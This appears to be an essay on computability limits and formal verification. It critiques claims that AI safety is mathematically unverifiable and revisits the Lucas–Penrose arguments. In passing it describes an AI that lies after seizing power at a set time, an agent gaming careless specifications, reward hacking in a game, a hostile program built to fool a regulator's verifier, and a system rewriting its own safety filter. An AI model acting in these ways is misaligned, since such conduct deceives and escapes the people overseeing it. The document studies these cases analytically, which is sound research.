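(0, 9) → (4, 6) → (7, 12) → (7, 30) → (1, 75) → (36, 12) → (36, 30) → (27, 84) → (8, 195).

The Lean proof shows that the machine halts if and only if this sequence reaches one of the halting cases, but not whether it ever does. The system has restated the halting question for each of the 11 machines as a question about arithmetic, and all 11 are still open.

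Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call these 11 machines "Cryptids", the community's name for machines whose halting depends on a hard mathematical problem. Their definition requires only a compact description and an unresolved outcome, while the community also expects the underlying problem to be difficult. Hardly anyone has had time to try these problems, so some may turn out to be easy. Conway proved that no program can answer every question of this general type, but that doesn't show that any of the 11 is independent of ZFC. The idea that six-state machines lie near the limit of what ZFC can prove is speculative, as the researchers acknowledge.

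In the discussion of Stérin's experiments, Joseph Myers guessed that no reasonable formal system small enough to write down within the physical universe can prove the value of BB(7) or BB(8). When another participant asked for an argument, Myers gave only general reasons, such as how fast the difficulty must grow with the number of states. Timothy Chow suspected that a small machine with no elementary solution is typically hopeless, and asked whether any small machine had ever required advanced mathematics. The table of results from Dos Santos and colleagues includes a six-state machine whose published non-halting proof assumes the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a deep result in number theory. The theorem has already been proved, so assuming it saves the work of formalizing its proof but doesn't extend what mathematics can settle.

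### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but the statement may not be the one people wanted to prove. This matters more when a model writes both the program and the proof, because the model may find an easy way to satisfy a careless specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always outputs an empty list meets it. An endless loop also meets a specification that covers only runs that halt.

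A specification can also be empty because no input meets its conditions, so every program satisfies it. Finding one input that meets the conditions rules this out. If nobody finds one, proving that none exists can be as hard as proving that a program never halts. No program can satisfy certain other specifications, and AI agents proved this for some in the Vero benchmark of verified software.

The Gemini-based system faces a version of this problem, because its agent is allowed to rewrite the Lean statements it is trying to prove. Dos Santos and colleagues allow this because a first attempt often omits a boundary case, which makes the statement false and therefore unprovable. But the agent may not change the definition of the Turing machine or the starting tape. Every rule needs a proof, and every result of a rule must either halt or fit another rule. One component rejects proofs that use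 unauthorized axioms.

These conditions ensure that the rules are correct but not that they are useful, since rules that only restated the machine's instruction table would also satisfy them. Someone still has to read the final statements. The researchers write that they checked all of them by hand, but their results table marks several of the rediscoveries as proved in Lean and not checked by hand.

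## Arguments that the safety of AI systems cannot be verified

A familiar argument uses the undecidability of halting to conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe:

1. Safety is a property of a program's behavior, and some programs have it while others lack it.
2. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.
3. Therefore, nobody can prove that any AI system is safe.

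Premise 1 assumes an exact definition of safety, which is a lot to assume. If we had one, premise 2 would apply, but the conclusion still would not follow.

### From "no method for every program" to "no proof for this program"

Premise 2 means that every proposed decision program gives a wrong answer, or none, for at least one program. That program can be a different one each time. The conclusion, by contrast, rules out a proof for each AI system separately. A very short program is enough to refute it:

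```
input any question
output "I can't help with that"
```

If printing that sentence is harmless, the program is safe on every input, and reading its two lines is enough to prove it. Rice's theorem applies to this program just as it does to the most capable AI system, so the theorem can't imply that the programs it applies to are impossible to prove safe. The claim that only useless programs can be proved safe needs a different argument.

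Incompleteness seems to support the argument better, because it concerns particular programs. For example, someone could add a harmful last line to D, the program that searches a formal system F for a proof that D never halts. If F is consistent, the program never reaches that line, but F cannot prove this. So F can prove some safe programs safe, but not all of them. An engineer who wanted a proof for this one could delete the last line.

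The argument also appears in the press, as in RBC-Ukraine's 2026 news article *8 квадрильйонів років на перевірку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), whose headline goes on to say that scientists have proved safe AI impossible. The article correctly describes Rice's theorem as ruling out a program that can check arbitrary code. It then gives the theorem as the reason nobody can guarantee that an AI will always behave safely, and reports that scientists have given up trying to prove this. It attributes all this to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, apparently Rice's own 1953 paper.

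The article's figure of 8 quadrillion years comes from a route-planning problem unrelated to AI. A computer would need that long to find the shortest route through 30 cities if it tried every order at a billion orders per second. A method from 1962 needs only about 10^12 steps, which would take about a quarter of an hour at the same speed. The article's safety example has six settings with ten options each, and a computer checking a billion combinations per second could check all one million in a thousandth of a second.

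### Deciding whether a program causes harm

The best-known academic version is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They model a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input and acts on the world. To contain it, they want a gate that lets R run on an input if and only if the run will not harm humans. They show that no such gate exists by considering a program called *HaltHarm*:

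```
input a program T and an input I
run T on I
harm humans
```

Running T is only a computation and causes no harm itself, so *HaltHarm* causes harm exactly when T halts on I. A perfect gate would therefore decide the halting problem.

This proves more than premise 2, because *HaltHarm* is a single program and only its input varies. No method can predict, for every input, whether *HaltHarm* will cause harm. But *HaltHarm* is easy to prove unsafe, since it causes harm whenever T halts, so it is not an example of a safe program that lacks a proof of safety.

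To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate every Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. Neither assumption prevents a proof of safety. Replacing the last line of *HaltHarm* with "output 'done'" gives a program that can still simulate every Turing machine, and no method can predict for every input whether it will output "done". Yet the program is harmless on every input, because running T hurts nobody and the program never uses the harmful operation. A practical example is the microkernel seL4, which runs programs that its designers have never seen. The proof that the kernel meets its specification doesn't require predicting whether those programs halt.

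In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. A King's College London press release about this work, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), reports that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. The same reply applies here, because even if some questions about an expressive system are undecidable, others can have short proofs.

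The gate that Alfonseca and colleagues rule out is also unusually demanding, because it must let every harmless run proceed. A more cautious gate could block R unless someone supplies a proof that the run is harmless. If harm would show up at some definite step of the run, a consistent system that contains Q proves "this run never causes harm" only when that is true. The gate would therefore never let a harmful run through, though it would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case, some positive rate of error will remain in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but they don't consider that every error could be a harmless run that was blocked.

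"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" acknowledges that its theorem rules out only a single algorithm that works for every case, and that engineers verify restricted kinds of program. It replies that such restrictions are no use for superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world, but it doesn't prove this. Using a general-purpose language doesn't prevent verification, since the verified seL4 kernel is written in C. Taking in the state of the world does make verification difficult, but not because of the halting problem.

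Alfonseca and colleagues also compare the task to finding busy beavers. In 2021, nobody had worked out which five-state machines halt, and Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence with vastly more states would be harder to analyze. Researchers have since worked this out for every five-state machine. More importantly, the busy beaver problem requires an answer for every machine of a given size, and a single machine's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. For example, a machine with a million states whose every instruction is "move right" obviously never halts.

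### Finite hardware

One way to avoid undecidability is to consider only computers with finite memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that this doesn't help, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about statements that are true in every finite structure. A structure is a collection of objects, such as moments of time, memory cells and the symbols they hold, with relations between them.

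For any Turing machine M, we can write a statement that describes a complete run of M. A run that halts uses finitely many steps and cells, so the statement is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. Since no program can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, no program can decide which statements are true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify an AI system across all possible finite hardware.

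This is the same mistake as before, this time about statements instead of programs. No method works for every statement about all finite structures, but many such statements are easy to prove. For example, the proof that the division program gives the right answer covers numbers of every size, and therefore every computer with room for them. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the question is decidable for any one fixed configuration.

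He adds that even a single configuration can take an infeasible amount of time to check, and compares this to searching through the roughly 10^44 positions in chess. He notes that this is true only of the worst cases. For example, suppose a chess program checks each move against the rules just before making it, and resigns if the move is illegal. We can prove, without examining any of the 10^44 positions, that this program never makes an illegal move.

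### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita next considers a system that replaces its own code according to some rule. He proves that for certain rules, no program can decide in every case whether the old and new versions are either both safe or both unsafe. He infers that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be.

His own example refutes this inference. In it, a program counts as safe if it halts on every input. The rule produces a new version that behaves like the old one on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. The new version is therefore never safe, so if we already know that the current version is safe, an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The original question is undecidable only because it includes finding out whether the current version is safe.

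For some other rules, the inference is correct. Suppose the current version only prints the text of a program p, so we know it is safe, and the rule is that the next version runs p and then causes harm. The next version is safe exactly when p never halts, and no method can determine that for every p.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that we can certify a system permanently only if its behavior eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general. But version k of a system could answer every question with the number k and then install version k + 1. The system's behavior would never stop changing, yet a simple induction proves that every version would output only numbers.

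A more useful system could require a fixed checker to accept a proof that each new version meets a specification before installing it. The specification would also require the new version to use the same checker for its own replacement. A designer who trusts the checker and its formal system can conclude that every version will meet the specification. This doesn't overcome the Löbian obstacle, which limits what the system can prove about its own proofs, because the conclusion relies on the designer's trust in those proofs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply when a system can make only certain kinds of change, but says that this restriction would reduce its ability to improve.

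### Chains of supervisors

Another proposal is to have one AI system supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and therefore needs a supervisor of its own, so a chain of any length ends with a supervisor that nobody has certified.

This may well be a problem for a supervisor that has to work out for itself what another system will do. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler than the system it supervises. HOL Light's small kernel, for example, never rewrites itself but can check proofs about far larger programs. The chain then ends with a small piece of software that people can inspect. They still have to trust it, and the soundness bugs in Lean show that such trust can be misplaced, but they don't have to trust an unlimited series of AI systems.

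Gumbau Mezquita objects to weaker supervisors because they have blind spots. If a supervisor observes a system on finitely many inputs, a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others will pass. This is a sound objection to relying on tests. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* makes a similar point with two AI systems. One always tells humans the truth, while the other does so until it gains power over humanity at a set time, and then lies. No test before that time can distinguish the two.

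Gumbau Mezquita thinks every verifier has this weakness, because none can inspect infinitely many inputs in a finite time. But a verifier can also read the program. The proof that *Odd* never halts, for example, covers infinitely many steps. A verifier reading an ordinary program could find an instruction to start lying at midnight, but in a trained neural network that instruction may be spread over millions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. The objection to testing is therefore much more serious for current AI systems than for conventional software.

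### Compliance and complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a version of Chaitin's theorem instead of the halting problem. He encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the complexity of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Hasan proves that for any sound formal system T whose theorems a program can list, and for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form

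$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

The proof follows Chaitin's. A program that searched T for a statement of this form and output its x would need only about log₂ n bits beyond a fixed set of instructions, so for large n, x would be too simple for the statement to be true.

This proof never uses P, so we could replace P(x) with "x = x" and leave everything else unchanged. T cannot prove that x has high complexity, so it also cannot prove that x has high complexity and complies. Similarly, a consistent PA cannot prove "2 + 2 = 4 and PA is consistent", but it can prove 2 + 2 = 4.

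Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. He assumes only that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least some fixed positive fraction of the strings of length m are compliant. The policy "x has an even number of digits" satisfies this assumption, yet a verifier can prove compliance for every compliant string, however complex, by counting its digits.

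Realistic policies can work in the same way. Suppose a self-driving car must keep enough distance to stop. At 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters. The record of the situation may include gigabytes of camera noise, which makes its complexity enormous, but proving that the car complied only requires extracting a few numbers and doing the arithmetic. Whenever a program can check a policy case by case, the trace of a successful check is a proof of compliance.

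Compliance can be unprovable if the policy is about whether a program runs forever. For example, a policy might require the AI to output a program that never halts. If the AI outputs D, it complies, but F cannot prove that it does. This is ordinary incompleteness and does not depend on how complex the case is.

Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But his conclusion undermines this proposal, because when T cannot certify a compliant case, there is no proof in T to attach.

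### When someone does face the general problem

The pessimists have a better case when nobody can choose which program to verify. If a regulator promises to approve every safe AI system and reject every unsafe one, whatever developers submit, Rice's theorem does show that no program can do the job. A hostile developer who has a copy of the regulator's verifier, V, can even construct a program that it gets wrong:

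```
run V on my own text
if V approves, cause harm
otherwise, do nothing harmful
```

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses a program like this to prove that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems. If V approves only programs it can correctly prove safe, it never approves this one. The program is then harmless, so V has rejected a safe program but hasn't approved a dangerous one.

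In practice, a cautious verifier may reject too many useful systems to be acceptable. If it rejects nearly all of them, developers will want to avoid it, and a country with a strict regulator may lose business to one without. Rice's theorem does not help to determine how many useful systems such a verifier would reject, and the question remains open.

A developer who lets a system replace itself with any program at all faces a similar problem. The new version might not keep the old one's checker, so a proof that the current version behaves well may not apply to its successors. Someone could still prove a particular system safe if its code made clear what it would install, but no method works for every system of this kind.

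Developers of neural networks don't fully choose their programs either. They choose the network's structure and training data, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody chose those weights with an invariant in mind, so a proof is much harder to find than for a program written to be verified, although one may still exist. The developers can also reject the network and train another.

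### Building a system in order to verify it

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. Both proposals require a proof for a single system that is built so that people can verify it, not a method that can judge every program.

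Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson from undecidability. They suggest starting with a finite set of components that people have proved safe and combining them in ways that preserve safety. This yields infinitely many systems, each safe because of how it was built.

They also want every AI system to be certain to halt, and claim that this makes its other properties decidable. Halting alone is not enough. Consider this program, for any p and x:

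```
input n
run p on x for n steps
if p has halted, cause harm
otherwise, output "no problem"
```

For any program p and input x, one can construct a program that halts on every input and is safe if and only if p never halts on x. A method that could decide safety for every program that always halts would therefore decide the halting problem. The question becomes decidable if input size is also limited. Melo and colleagues observe that a network that always halts and takes L bits of input has only 2^L possible inputs, so one could in principle check them all.

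Incompleteness is also no obstacle for such a network. If all its outputs are acceptable, and a program can recognize acceptable outputs, Peano arithmetic can prove that they are all acceptable by listing every input with a trace of the computation. The difficulty is the length of the proof, since a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible inputs.

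Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A program called a judge examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces anything unacceptable with a fixed harmless answer. The proof has only two cases, because every output is either one the judge approved or the harmless answer. The proof holds for any network that halts, whatever its size, and doesn't require understanding how the network works.

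This kind of filter checks one output at a time. An AI agent runs a model in a loop and acts on the results, so it may never stop. Its steps may also be harmful together even if each is acceptable alone. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They would like a system to have few enough final states, perhaps 32, for experts to examine each one.

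They also suggest rewarding the agent according to

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that increases with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This gives an agent that maximizes U a reason to stop. It doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will actually maximize U, so the counter is the safer choice.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting and finite memory make safety decidable only for one configuration at a time, while a system that modifies itself may produce others. He also points out that checking even one configuration can be infeasible. Both are reasonable objections to a plan to check every input, but they are weaker against the filter, because its two-case proof doesn't depend on the machine's size or require searching its states. The proof does assume that the filter stays in place, so a system that can rewrite its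 own filter needs either a separate proof that it won't or a barrier that prevents it.

### Difficulties that do not depend on halting

With a filter, most of the problem becomes defining the judge. Melo and colleagues accept that this is the main practical difficulty, but their paper mostly assumes that someone has already solved it. They give the example of an AI whose designers want it to finish a game but reward it for its score. The AI may find that some unwanted behavior earns more points than finishing. A proof that it maximizes its score would then be valid even though the AI would not do what its designers wanted. AI companies already use filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but Melo and colleagues note that these learn from examples what to block, so they come without a proof.

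Even with a good definition of harm, a proof about a program directly covers only its outputs, not their effects in the world. Suppose engineers prove that an insulin pump never delivers more than a certain dose per hour. Whether that dose is safe depends on the patient, what the patient has eaten and whether the sensor is working. To prove that the pump never harms anyone, the engineers would need a mathematical model of all these things, and the proof would be reliable only to the extent that the model was accurate. For a general-purpose AI system, the model would also have to cover people, organizations and other AI systems. Nobody has such a model, and solving the halting problem would not provide one.

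Some goals may also conflict. Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, analyze a game in which an AI gives public advice to an attacker and a defender who both know less, or can compute less, than the AI. They prove that giving advice that helps the defender involves a fundamental trade-off when the attacker can read it too. For example, an explanation of a software flaw helps both the people who want to fix it and the people who want to exploit it. Such a trade-off limits what any AI system can achieve, whether or not anyone can verify the system.

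The size of neural networks is a more immediate problem. Many networks consist of units that each output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. For all the inputs that make the same units output zero, the network reduces to one linear formula, so a single calculation can check the whole group. Melo and colleagues suggest going through these groups instead of the individual inputs. This helps with small networks, but 1,000 units have about 10^301 possible combinations of which ones output zero. Usually only some of these can occur, but large networks have far more than 1,000 units, and language models also contain operations that don't reduce to linear formulas.

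Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that advanced AI would help verify AI systems by writing proofs and by working out what computation a trained network performs. If researchers could extract that computation as an ordinary program, they could verify that program and run it instead of the network. AI systems can also write conventional software together with a proof that it is correct, so nobody has to verify the AI system that wrote it. This approach works much better for software that people know how to specify, such as a sorting routine or an operating-system kernel, than for an assistant that has to answer whatever anyone asks.

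## Whether the limits separate human reasoners from machines

Anyone who believes that a formal system F is consistent can conclude that the program D, which searches F for a proof that D never halts, runs forever. F cannot prove this if it is consistent. The philosopher John Lucas concluded in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that no machine can fully match the human mind. The mathematician Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and inferred that the brain must use physical processes that no program can simulate.

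### The argument and its disputed premise

In terms of programs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person is a machine. Then a program could list everything the person can establish about which programs halt, and these statements are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, so it cannot prove that D never halts.
3. The person can see that D never halts.
4. So the person can establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts step 1.

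Lucas describes this as a game. His opponent proposes a machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas replies with a truth that the machine cannot produce. Alan Turing had dismissed such victories as petty in 1950, because another machine could always answer the question that defeated the first. Lucas replies that the mind would have to be one particular machine, so he needs to find only one failure for each. He is right, even though the failures differ from machine to machine. Building a machine that keeps adding its own consistency as an axiom doesn't help his opponent either, because it is still a program and has its own D.

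The trouble is premise 3, because the proof about D shows only that D never halts *if F is consistent*. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers what would follow if some sound system F did capture a person's reasoning. F could prove the conditional but not its own consistency. The person would likewise be able to follow Gödel's proof but not to establish that F is consistent, which premise 3 requires.

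Lucas accepts that his argument needs the machine to be consistent and that nobody has an absolute proof that it is. He argues that a mind, unlike a formal system, can give informal reasons for believing itself consistent. His reasons are that people withdraw a contradiction when they notice one, won't assert just anything, and can resolve to stay consistent. But such a resolution doesn't show that there are no contradictions left to find. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed obvious until someone derived a contradiction from it.

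His reasons also concern a different claim from premise 3. Hilary Putnam (1995), in a review titled *Shadows of the mind*, points out that "the methods mathematicians use are consistent" is an ordinary claim about people. Premise 3 requires a very complicated mathematical statement about a particular program. Someone could be confident that mathematicians' methods are consistent and have no opinion about that statement, because they wouldn't recognize the program as a description of their own methods.

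Stanislaw Krajewski, in *Did Godel prove that we are not machines?*, objects that the argument begs the question and even implies that Lucas is inconsistent. Either problem could arise, depending on which machines Lucas answers. If he told every machine "your D never halts," he would be wrong about the inconsistent ones. To avoid mistakes while still beating every consistent machine, he would have to pick out exactly the consistent systems. No program can list those, because for any program P one can write a system that is inconsistent exactly when P halts. Crediting Lucas with this ability already assumes that he is not a program.

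### Machines that make mistakes

Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that its own D never halts, so premise 2 fails. Lucas replies that human contradictions are more like malfunctions than rules. He also considers a machine that, whenever it has proved both a statement and its negation, rejects the longer proof, but he dismisses it as too arbitrary to resemble rational thought.

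A less arbitrary machine could retract earlier claims. In his review, Putnam notes that a program simulating real mathematicians would have to do this, since they sometimes retract results, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. Lucas had claimed that it applies to any machine that follows definite rules. But the system described earlier starts by claiming that every program runs forever, then withdraws the claim for each program that halts. The claims it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and they include "D never halts" for every consistent F. No program can list exactly the claims that are never withdrawn, so they are not the theorems of a formal system.

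Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, says that individual errors don't affect his argument because mathematicians can correct them. He is concerned with what people can establish in principle. Putnam thinks this changes the subject, since even if no program describes an ideal mathematician, a program might still describe every actual one. Penrose asks how mere programs could strive towards an ideal that no program can reach. But programs can approximate uncomputable things. The deciders for busy beaver machines settle more and more cases, although no program will settle all of them.

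### A program that nobody can judge

Penrose draws a more careful conclusion from Gödel's theorem than Lucas does. He concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound, and he remarks that none of the nine critics disputed this. Chalmers and Putnam largely accept it, but they deny that it rules out people being programs.

Putnam imagines a program as long as the New York telephone directory. It might produce exactly the proofs that an ideal mathematician would accept, and people could see that each step is valid, but no one could tell from the code that it produces only such proofs. According to Putnam, Penrose considered programs that people could fully understand and programs too long to write down, overlooking those that people could print but not understand. Chalmers adds that a simulation of a brain need not divide into recognizable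 axioms and rules. One can always convert it into an equivalent formal system, but that system's rules may be as complicated as the brain. Paul Benacerraf had similarly concluded in 1967 that Gödel's theorems leave open the possibility that a person is a machine but cannot know which one.

We might find out by examining the brain, but Chalmers points out that we would then be using outside evidence. F together with laboratory evidence could establish that F is consistent without contradiction, because the theorem only prevents F from doing so unaided.

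Penrose finds it implausible that natural selection produced a sound algorithm that reaches beyond standard set theory, since our ancestors had no use for one. He thinks evolution more likely favored a general ability to understand. That seems reasonable, but a general ability could be computable too. His other reply is that even if a mathematical robot's final program were unfathomable, its builders would know the learning procedure that produced it. They might then be able to write the program down, but they still wouldn't know that its theorems are true. Similarly, developers of neural networks know exactly how they trained their networks but can't infer from this that the networks' answers will be right.

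### What follows from assuming "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F and judge it. In Chalmers's simplified form, with D in place of Gödel's statement, a mathematician reasons:

1. Suppose I am F, meaning that F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning.
2. I am sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption that I am F. Adding a true assumption to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound, and the program D for F′ never halts.
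4. I have just worked this out from the assumption that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove it.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove it. So I am not F.

Chalmers thinks this argument avoids the obvious flaws of the earlier ones, and he locates the problem in step 2. He supposes that belief meets the three conditions that provability meets in the second incompleteness theorem. For example, someone who believes A and believes that A implies B also believes B. He then adds the belief "I do not believe any contradiction". With belief in place of provability, the proof of the second theorem now leads to a contradiction. The proof never uses the assumption that the believer is a program, so Chalmers blames the contradiction on the claim to know one's own soundness.

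Penrose answers that self-trust is harmless if it covers only a restricted class of statements. He imagines a being that asserts exactly the true statements of the form "P never halts" and privately believes that it makes no mistakes. Chalmers's contradiction depends on a statement equivalent to "I do not believe this statement". For this being, no such statement has the form "P never halts", so it never has to assert one.

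This is a fair answer to the claim that self-trust is always contradictory, but it doesn't help if the reasoner is a program. Suppose a program runs every program that F proves will run forever, and stops if any of them halts. F's proofs of non-halting are all correct exactly when this program never stops, and a consistent F with enough arithmetic cannot prove that it never stops. Both men can agree about that. Penrose also believes that mathematicians can know their own methods are sound, but this restates premise 3, and his imaginary being is no evidence that people resemble it. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, concludes that if Penrose cannot doubt his mathematical beliefs, it follows only that he can never be convinced that his reasoning is computable.

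### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems" (quoted in Barcsák, 2025, *The Ethics of Logic*). A Diophantine problem concerns whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, and one can restate any question about whether a program halts in this form. "Absolutely unsolvable" means that no human proof could settle the problem, whatever axioms people came to accept as evident.

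Suppose a program could list every non-halting fact that people can in principle prove, and that these proofs never lead to a falsehood. Then some program like D searches this list for the statement that it itself never halts. It runs forever, but that statement is not on the list, so people cannot prove it. Unlike Lucas, Gödel doesn't claim that anyone can see that the statement is true.

No one could identify such a program and prove that the question of whether it halts is absolutely unsolvable. As with Antihydra and ZF, such a proof would show that the program never halts, and so would settle the question.

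The disjunction still assumes that idealized human reasoning is free of error, and that "everything people can in principle prove" is a definite collection of statements. Avron (2020) questions a claim of consensus about the disjunction and lists half a dozen works that criticize it. He also finds that no two of the published versions he compares are equivalent. Gödel himself favored the view that the human mind surpasses any machine. Wilfried Sieg traces this view from 1939, when Gödel claimed that machines could never replace mathematicians, to a 1972 note in which Gödel was still trying to argue for it.

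### An AI system that never errs and is trusted not to

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use similar ideas to compare an AI system with its users. They say that their aim is narrower than that of Lucas and Penrose, because they don't try to separate human reasoning from every possible AI system. Their system may answer a question or output "don't know", and they define three properties:

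- *Accuracy*: whenever the system answers, the answer is correct. If it makes random choices, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- *Trust*: a group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- *Human-level reasoning*: if a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system has all three. Suppose first that the system A always stops and makes no random choices. They construct this program:

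```
if A outputs "always halts" for the program with text me:
    loop forever
otherwise:
    halt
```

If A outputs "always halts", the program loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A never gives that answer, so the program reaches its last line and halts. Users who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program halts, but A itself cannot give a verdict.

If A sometimes runs forever, the program might get stuck waiting for it. The general version avoids running A by taking a record of a finished run as input:

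```
input a program P and a record T
if T is a valid record of A concluding that P always halts:
    run P on (P, T) and output "Not" followed by the result
otherwise:
    output 0
```

Checking a finite record always finishes. If A is accurate, line 3 runs P only when P halts on every input, so the whole program always halts. Now suppose a record existed of A concluding that the program itself always halts. Given its own text and that record, the program would have to output "Not" followed by its own output. No finite text equals "Not" followed by itself, so the program would call itself forever.

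Panigrahy and Sharan infer that A can never output "always halts" for this program. This inference holds only if A is accurate, since an inaccurate A could give that answer and be wrong. Their theorem assumes accuracy, so it still holds. It also covers systems that make random choices, because a single possible record of the wrong answer would be enough.

### Harmful programs and calibrated answers

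The construction extends to any property covered by Rice's theorem, provided that A always stops and that running A doesn't give a program the property. The new program runs A on its own text. If A classifies the program as having the property, the program behaves like one that lacks it; otherwise, it behaves like one that has it. When the property is harmlessness, this is the program that a hostile developer could submit to a regulator's verifier, and people who trust the verifier know that the program is harmless.

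Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If A answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program's chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and the same goes for "does not halt". This is stricter than ordinary calibration because A has to be roughly right about each program separately. Ordinary calibration requires only that, for example, about 70% of the programs given a 70% chance of halting do halt.

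The program for this case estimates p by repeatedly running A on the program's own text. It loops forever if p seems to be above one half and halts if p seems to be below. The test is correct at least 99% of the time unless p is exactly one half. In that case, the test ends with probability at most 10%.

| Probability p that A answers "halts" | Chance that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
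| Above 0.5 | At most 1% | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 10% | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 99% | No |
| 0 | At least 99% | Possibly |

A calibrated system that always stops therefore never gives the right answer, "halts". Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that it must output "don't know" every time, but their proof doesn't show this, because the margin of 0.25 would allow it to output "does not halt" a quarter of the time. Their conclusion about human-level reasoning requires only that the system never gives the right answer.

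### What the users have proved

The users' proof depends on A's accuracy, which they assume. Panigrahy and Sharan let users base this assumption on tests, theory or both, and accept that it can be mistaken. But their definition of human-level reasoning asks for a *provably* correct solution. If a proof may rest on a true but unproved assumption, proofs become very easy. For example, if Antihydra never halts, someone could "prove" that it never halts by assuming it.

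If such assumptions don't count, the users have proved only that the program halts *if A is accurate*. A's permitted answers don't include that conditional statement, but a system that writes proofs could prove it from the program's text, as F does for D.

Some users may have a proof that A is accurate. If A searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic up to some time limit, ZFC can prove that its answers are right, so people or machines that reason in ZFC can settle whether the program halts. The group that trusts A could also consist entirely of machines that have "A is accurate" as an axiom. The theorem therefore separates A from whoever trusts it, whether or not they are human.

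One could give A the same axiom. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that this creates a new system, A′, which can settle the old program but not the corresponding program for A′. They are right, but the users also need a new assumption to settle the new program. They must trust A′, and trusting A doesn't automatically justify that.

They also accept that the result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. More speculatively, they suggest that programs that call the system judging them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. That could well happen, but such programs would be a problem mainly for someone who needed a verdict from that particular system.

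### The same trap for a person

McCullough describes a person who has promised to answer truthfully by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button. The experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Either answer would be false, so the person presses neither. The correct answer is "no", which the person knows but cannot give with the buttons.

McCullough then replaces the buttons with probes that read the person's beliefs and flash a "yes" or a "no" light. The question becomes whether the "no" light will flash. Suppose the person reasons, "My beliefs are never wrong, so the 'no' light won't flash." Forming that belief makes the light flash, so the belief is false. Thinking harder doesn't help, and the result doesn't depend on whether a program could simulate the person's brain.

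Suppose a program emails its own text to Alice at noon and asks whether it will halt. If she replies "it halts" before midnight, the program loops forever; otherwise it halts at midnight. If Alice never makes a false claim, she won't send that reply, because sending it would make it false, so the program will halt. Her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can say at noon that the program will halt. If we extend Panigrahy and Sharan's definition to people and to programs that send email, Alice is not a human-level reasoner.

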